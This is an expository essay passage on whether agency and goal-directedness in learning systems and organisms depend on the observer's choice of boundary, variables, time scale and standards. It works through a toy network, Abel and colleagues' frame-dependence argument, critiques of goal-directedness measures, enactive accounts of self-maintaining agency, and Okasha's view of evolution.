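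Suppose the reward has long been on the left and then either moves to the right permanently or starts changing sides after every trial. In the alternating case, once the memory of earlier trials has faded, h is 0.11 after each trial that favoured left. The network therefore goes left when the reward has moved to the right, and it is wrong every time. Retraining could change the weight of 0.2 in its update to −0.2, which would make it choose correctly every time.

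| What counts as the learner | Time allowed | Reward moves to the right for good | Reward changes sides every trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| The weights, with h as an input | Any | Same rule | Same rule |
| The weights and h | 1 trial | Still goes left | Still goes left |
| The weights and h | 20 trials | Goes to the side that pays | Goes to the side that doesn't |
| The weights, h and the training | Enough to retrain | Goes to the side that pays | Goes to the side that pays |

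If h is outside the boundary, the rule "go left if h is above zero" never changes, and the network is like the frozen mouse that responds to cheese it can see. If h is inside, the network is goal-adaptive when the reward moves permanently, but only if the researcher waits long enough. When the reward alternates, only the system that includes the training adapts. Researchers who prefer different rows would agree about everything the network does but disagree about whether it is an agent.

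### Four properties and their frames

In *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, David Abel and colleagues argue that any measurement of a system's agency requires a *reference frame*, a set of commitments that the observer makes independently of the system. They argue that each of four properties an agent needs depends on such a commitment.

The first property is a boundary. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a stick, which may count as part of the person holding it or part of the surroundings, depending on how the person is using it. In a learning system, the boundary might enclose the random number generator and every layer of the neural network, or only the last few layers. Abel and colleagues cite work by Nan Jiang showing that moving the boundary can change which policy is optimal.

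An agent must also be the source of its own actions. A bird flapping its wings meets this condition, but a wall knocked down by a wrecking ball hardly does. An observer who uses a causal model to decide such cases must choose its variables, and Abel and colleagues conclude that one plausible choice may reveal an agent where another does not. The thermometer example doesn't quite establish this, since all three models contain an agent. The thermostat is a better example, because Kenton and colleagues count it as an agent only together with its designers.

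The third property is a goal. Any behaviour fits some goal, so an observer needs a principle, such as simplicity or usefulness for prediction, to tell meaningful goals from meaningless ones.

Whether a system adapts depends on which changes in behaviour count. A policy that takes different actions in different states adapts if any change in output counts. It doesn't adapt if the observer requires a change in the rule for choosing actions, because it always takes the same action in the same state.

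Abel and colleagues describe their argument as purely philosophical. They do not define a frame mathematically or give a formal proof. They also leave open how to choose a frame, though they suggest predictive power as a possible guide.

A claim can be relative to a frame and still be precise. If a passenger walks forward at 1 metre per second in a train moving at 30, the passenger's speed is 1 relative to the train and 31 relative to the ground. Both numbers are exact, a simple rule converts one into the other, and observers on the train and on the ground agree about whether the passenger bumps into anyone. Three of the four properties can work much like this. Once a researcher has fixed the boundary, the variables, the time allowed and the changes that count, an experiment determines the verdict. There is no general rule for converting verdicts between frames, although causal abstraction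 and Kenton and colleagues' method of removing variables from a graph provide part of one.

The comparison with velocity is weaker for goals, because an observer who chooses a frame of reference doesn't also get to choose the passenger's speed in it. An observer who can freely choose both the candidate goals and the standard for a meaningful goal can reach any verdict, including that a rock has the goal of being a rock. To prevent this, the observer has to fix both before looking at the behaviour, and the standard must be one that some systems fail.

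The definition of an agent in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds* (2026) requires the observer to state what counts as outside the system, which large-scale states to treat as objects, how far ahead to look for effects and for stability, and which policy maintains the system. Verdicts are comparable only if they share these choices. Once the choices are stated, a claim such as "this network adapts within 20 trials" has a definite meaning for each kind of change, and it is false when the reward alternates.

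### Whether goal-directedness is objective

Rajcic and Søgaard argue that a measure of goal-directedness shows only how well a formal model fits a system and cannot reveal an objective property of the system.

Some of their objections concern measures of behaviour such as maximum entropy goal-directedness (MEG). If a maze contains no cheese, every route is equally good for finding cheese, so a mouse that wants cheese may behave just like one that wanders at random. The same is true if every route ends in a black hole. MEG is zero in the maze without cheese, but they point out that no behaviour could score higher there. This seems a reason to say that the maze provides no evidence about whether the mouse wants cheese, and that a researcher could look for evidence by putting the cheese back.

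Their objection about detail is harder to answer. A mouse that runs to the cheese may want that particular piece, any cheese, one of its ingredients or just to stop being hungry, and it may or may not want cheese it can eat only later. Every goal can be divided further in this way. An experimenter can separate two goals by finding a situation where they lead to different actions, as researchers did with the agents trained to find red crosses, but nobody can do this for every pair. So any claim about the mouse's goal is relative to the alternatives someone has tested, although the experimenter doesn't control which of those alternatives the mouse's behaviour supports.

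Rajcic and Søgaard also argue that the calculations become unmanageable when agents respond to one another. Suppose two mice compete for the cheese and one sees the other walking away from it. The mouse walking away may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. To find the best strategies, a modeller has to work out what each mouse thinks the other is thinking, and the work grows exponentially with the number of possible decisions. This is a serious practical limit, but a quantity can be objective even if it is impractical to calculate. For example, whether a move wins from a given chess position is a matter of fact, even when the position is too complicated for anyone to analyse completely.

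Another problem with testing a system's internals is that two systems may pursue the same goal with completely different internal workings. Part of a goal may also lie outside the system, as when a mouse is aware only of looking for something yellow and the yellow thing is cheese. Rajcic and Søgaard trained up to 1,000 simple networks, each on one of two classification tasks, then trained separate classifiers to tell from a network's weights which task it had learned. The classifiers did no better than chance, and Rajcic and Søgaard conclude that networks do not encode goals directly.

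The experiment supports only the narrower conclusion that raw weights are hard to read. Many sets of weights perform the same calculation, and running each network on a few examples from both tasks would probably have shown which task it had learned. In the Sokoban network, researchers found plans by reading activations instead of weights, and they could change the network's route by altering a plan. But they had to decide what to look for, so their success doesn't show that a probe could find a goal nobody had thought of.

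Part of the disagreement is about the word "objective". Rajcic and Søgaard are right that these measures aren't objective if the word means independent of every modelling choice. But MEG is objective in the weaker sense that two researchers who use the same policy, utility function and environment will calculate the same score. Rajcic and Søgaard do not think such measures are fundamentally misguided, as long as researchers state their assumptions prominently and use the measures only where they suit the setting.

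They would prefer to observe how agents behave in realistic simulations, without attributing goals to them. They acknowledge that people's uses of language models will change, so a simulation may go out of date. A simulation also shows only what agents do in the circumstances it includes. To predict what agents would do in other circumstances, researchers need a hypothesis, and one about goals may be the best available.

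### Goals that come from staying alive

Some researchers in biology and in *enactive* cognitive science, which explains minds through how living things maintain themselves, don't accept that an observer has to supply the boundary or the goal. *A Mathematical Formalization of Self-Determining Agency* (2026) makes the related objection that verdicts reached through the intentional stance may vary with how much agency the observer assumes.

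*Defining Agency* (Barandiaran, Di Paolo and Rohde, 2009) sets out three conditions for agency, which Abel and colleagues later adapted. An agent must define its own boundary, be the active source of its interaction with its surroundings, and regulate that interaction by its own norms. A kitten kept warm by its mother meets the first condition and benefits by its own norms, but it fails the second because the mother does the warming. Parkinson's tremors come from the person's own body but follow no norm. A bacterium that swims towards food meets all three.

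Their formal definition begins with a network of processes in which each process depends on at least one other and enables at least one other, so that none would last in isolation. The network is an agent if it also changes its interaction with its environment in ways that help keep some of these processes going. In a bacterium, chemical reactions produce the membrane that holds them together, and swimming towards food keeps the reactions supplied. Failing to find food is therefore bad for the bacterium itself, regardless of whether anyone observes it.

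By this standard, a learning procedure with an assigned objective has no goal of its own. When the one-parameter system had a learning rate of 0.3, its loss kept growing and the procedure went on applying the same rule, because a high loss did not endanger anything the procedure needed to keep running. Population-based training comes slightly closer to meeting the standard, since the outer loop replaces learners that score badly. But a learner's parts do not produce one another, and its actions do not keep them from breaking down.

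Barandiaran and colleagues also argue that an agent's boundary cannot come from an observer. The observer is an agent too, so a second observer would have to draw the first observer's boundary, and so on. But this regress arises only if someone must establish that the observer is an agent before using the boundary it draws. A computer program could draw a boundary and run Kenton and colleagues' experiments, and the results would be the same whether or not the program was an agent.

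Horibe and Suzuki (2025) apply the idea to AI in *Agency at the Interface*. They accept that deep learning systems, including language models, form compressed internal states that guide their behaviour. But they deny these systems agency because people specify the objective from outside, through a reward function, training data or human ratings. They grant minimal agency to bacteria such as *E. coli*, which suppresses its respiration genes when the temperature rises, in anticipation of a fall in oxygen. When experimenters reversed the usual relation between temperature and oxygen, the bacteria evolved to weaken this response. This change happened across generations and no single bacterium need have changed its rule, so it resembles retraining more than a policy that adapts while it runs.

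López-Díaz and Gershenson (2026), in *A Matter of Time*, point out that a flame, a hurricane, a thermostat and a cell can all show stable behaviour. If a preferred state that an observer can identify were enough for agency, the concept could not distinguish a cell's own norms from a function that a user assigns to a device. They think even Barandiaran and colleagues' definition is too permissive, because an agent must also adjust its behaviour in light of possible futures. They also caution that an internal purpose is only one sign among several and does not by itself separate every organism from every possible machine.

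Predictive and causal criteria don't require goals of this kind. To predict what a chess program will do when its attack fails, someone needs to know its goal, but not whether that goal came from a programmer or from a need to survive. Barandiaran (2025), in *Emergence and Autonomous Agency*, argues that agency marks a real difference between kinds of system, and that robots fall short of agency because they depend on people for their design and continued existence. Yet he explains goal-directedness with a passage from the philosopher Denis Walsh, which says that when conditions vary and the goal stays the same, the means change systematically. This is almost the same as the adaptation test, and it doesn't require metabolism.

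Where a goal comes from matters more for other questions, such as whether anything can be good or bad for the system, and it may help with some predictions. For example, a robot rewarded for pushing boxes has reason to save its battery only to the extent that this helps it push more boxes, whereas most of what a bacterium does helps keep it alive. But even an account based on self-maintenance leaves the observer with a choice. Barandiaran and colleagues allow several self-sustaining networks to overlap in the same material, including metabolism, patterns of brain activity and social habits, so anyone who asks what a person's goal is must specify which network they mean.

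### The organism or natural selection

In one sense, a bacterium's norms also come from outside it, because natural selection shaped the reactions they depend on. Evolutionary theorists therefore face a choice much like the one between a policy and its training process. In *Agents and Goals in Evolution* (2018), the philosopher Samir Okasha distinguishes between treating an evolved organism as the agent, with its traits as means to survival and reproduction, and treating natural selection as an agent that chooses among variants.

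Okasha is more sympathetic to treating the organism as the agent, provided its traits all serve a single overall goal, a condition he calls *unity of purpose*. The idea that selection aims at fitter organisms is harder to defend, because selection can lower average fitness. Suppose animals meet in pairs. Each has 3 offspring if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, it has 5 and the other has none. Defectors always have more offspring on average than cooperators in the same population, so they spread, and the population average falls from 3 towards 1. Retraining similarly raised the error from 1.25 to 2 in the supervised test of Krueger and colleagues. In both cases, the process favours whatever does best under present conditions, which then changes those conditions.

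When Kenton and colleagues count the training process as the agent, their choice corresponds to treating natural selection as an agent. The choice is easier to defend for training, because engineers write down the reward and usually keep it fixed while the policy changes, so there is a definite goal to test. Okasha's condition can be applied to a trained policy by checking whether its choices all fit one goal. The agents trained to find coloured shapes came fairly close to meeting it, since a single score for each object predicted most of their preferences. The language model that went out of its way to collect useless keys met it less well.

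The better choice of agent also depends on how far ahead someone wants to predict. A moth that flies into lamps may go on doing so all its life, much as a frozen policy may keep running past the coin. Over many generations near street lights, selection might produce moths that avoid them. A biologist predicting where a moth will fly tonight needs to know what that moth responds to, but predicting what moths will be like in a thousand generations requires knowing which ones leave more offspring.
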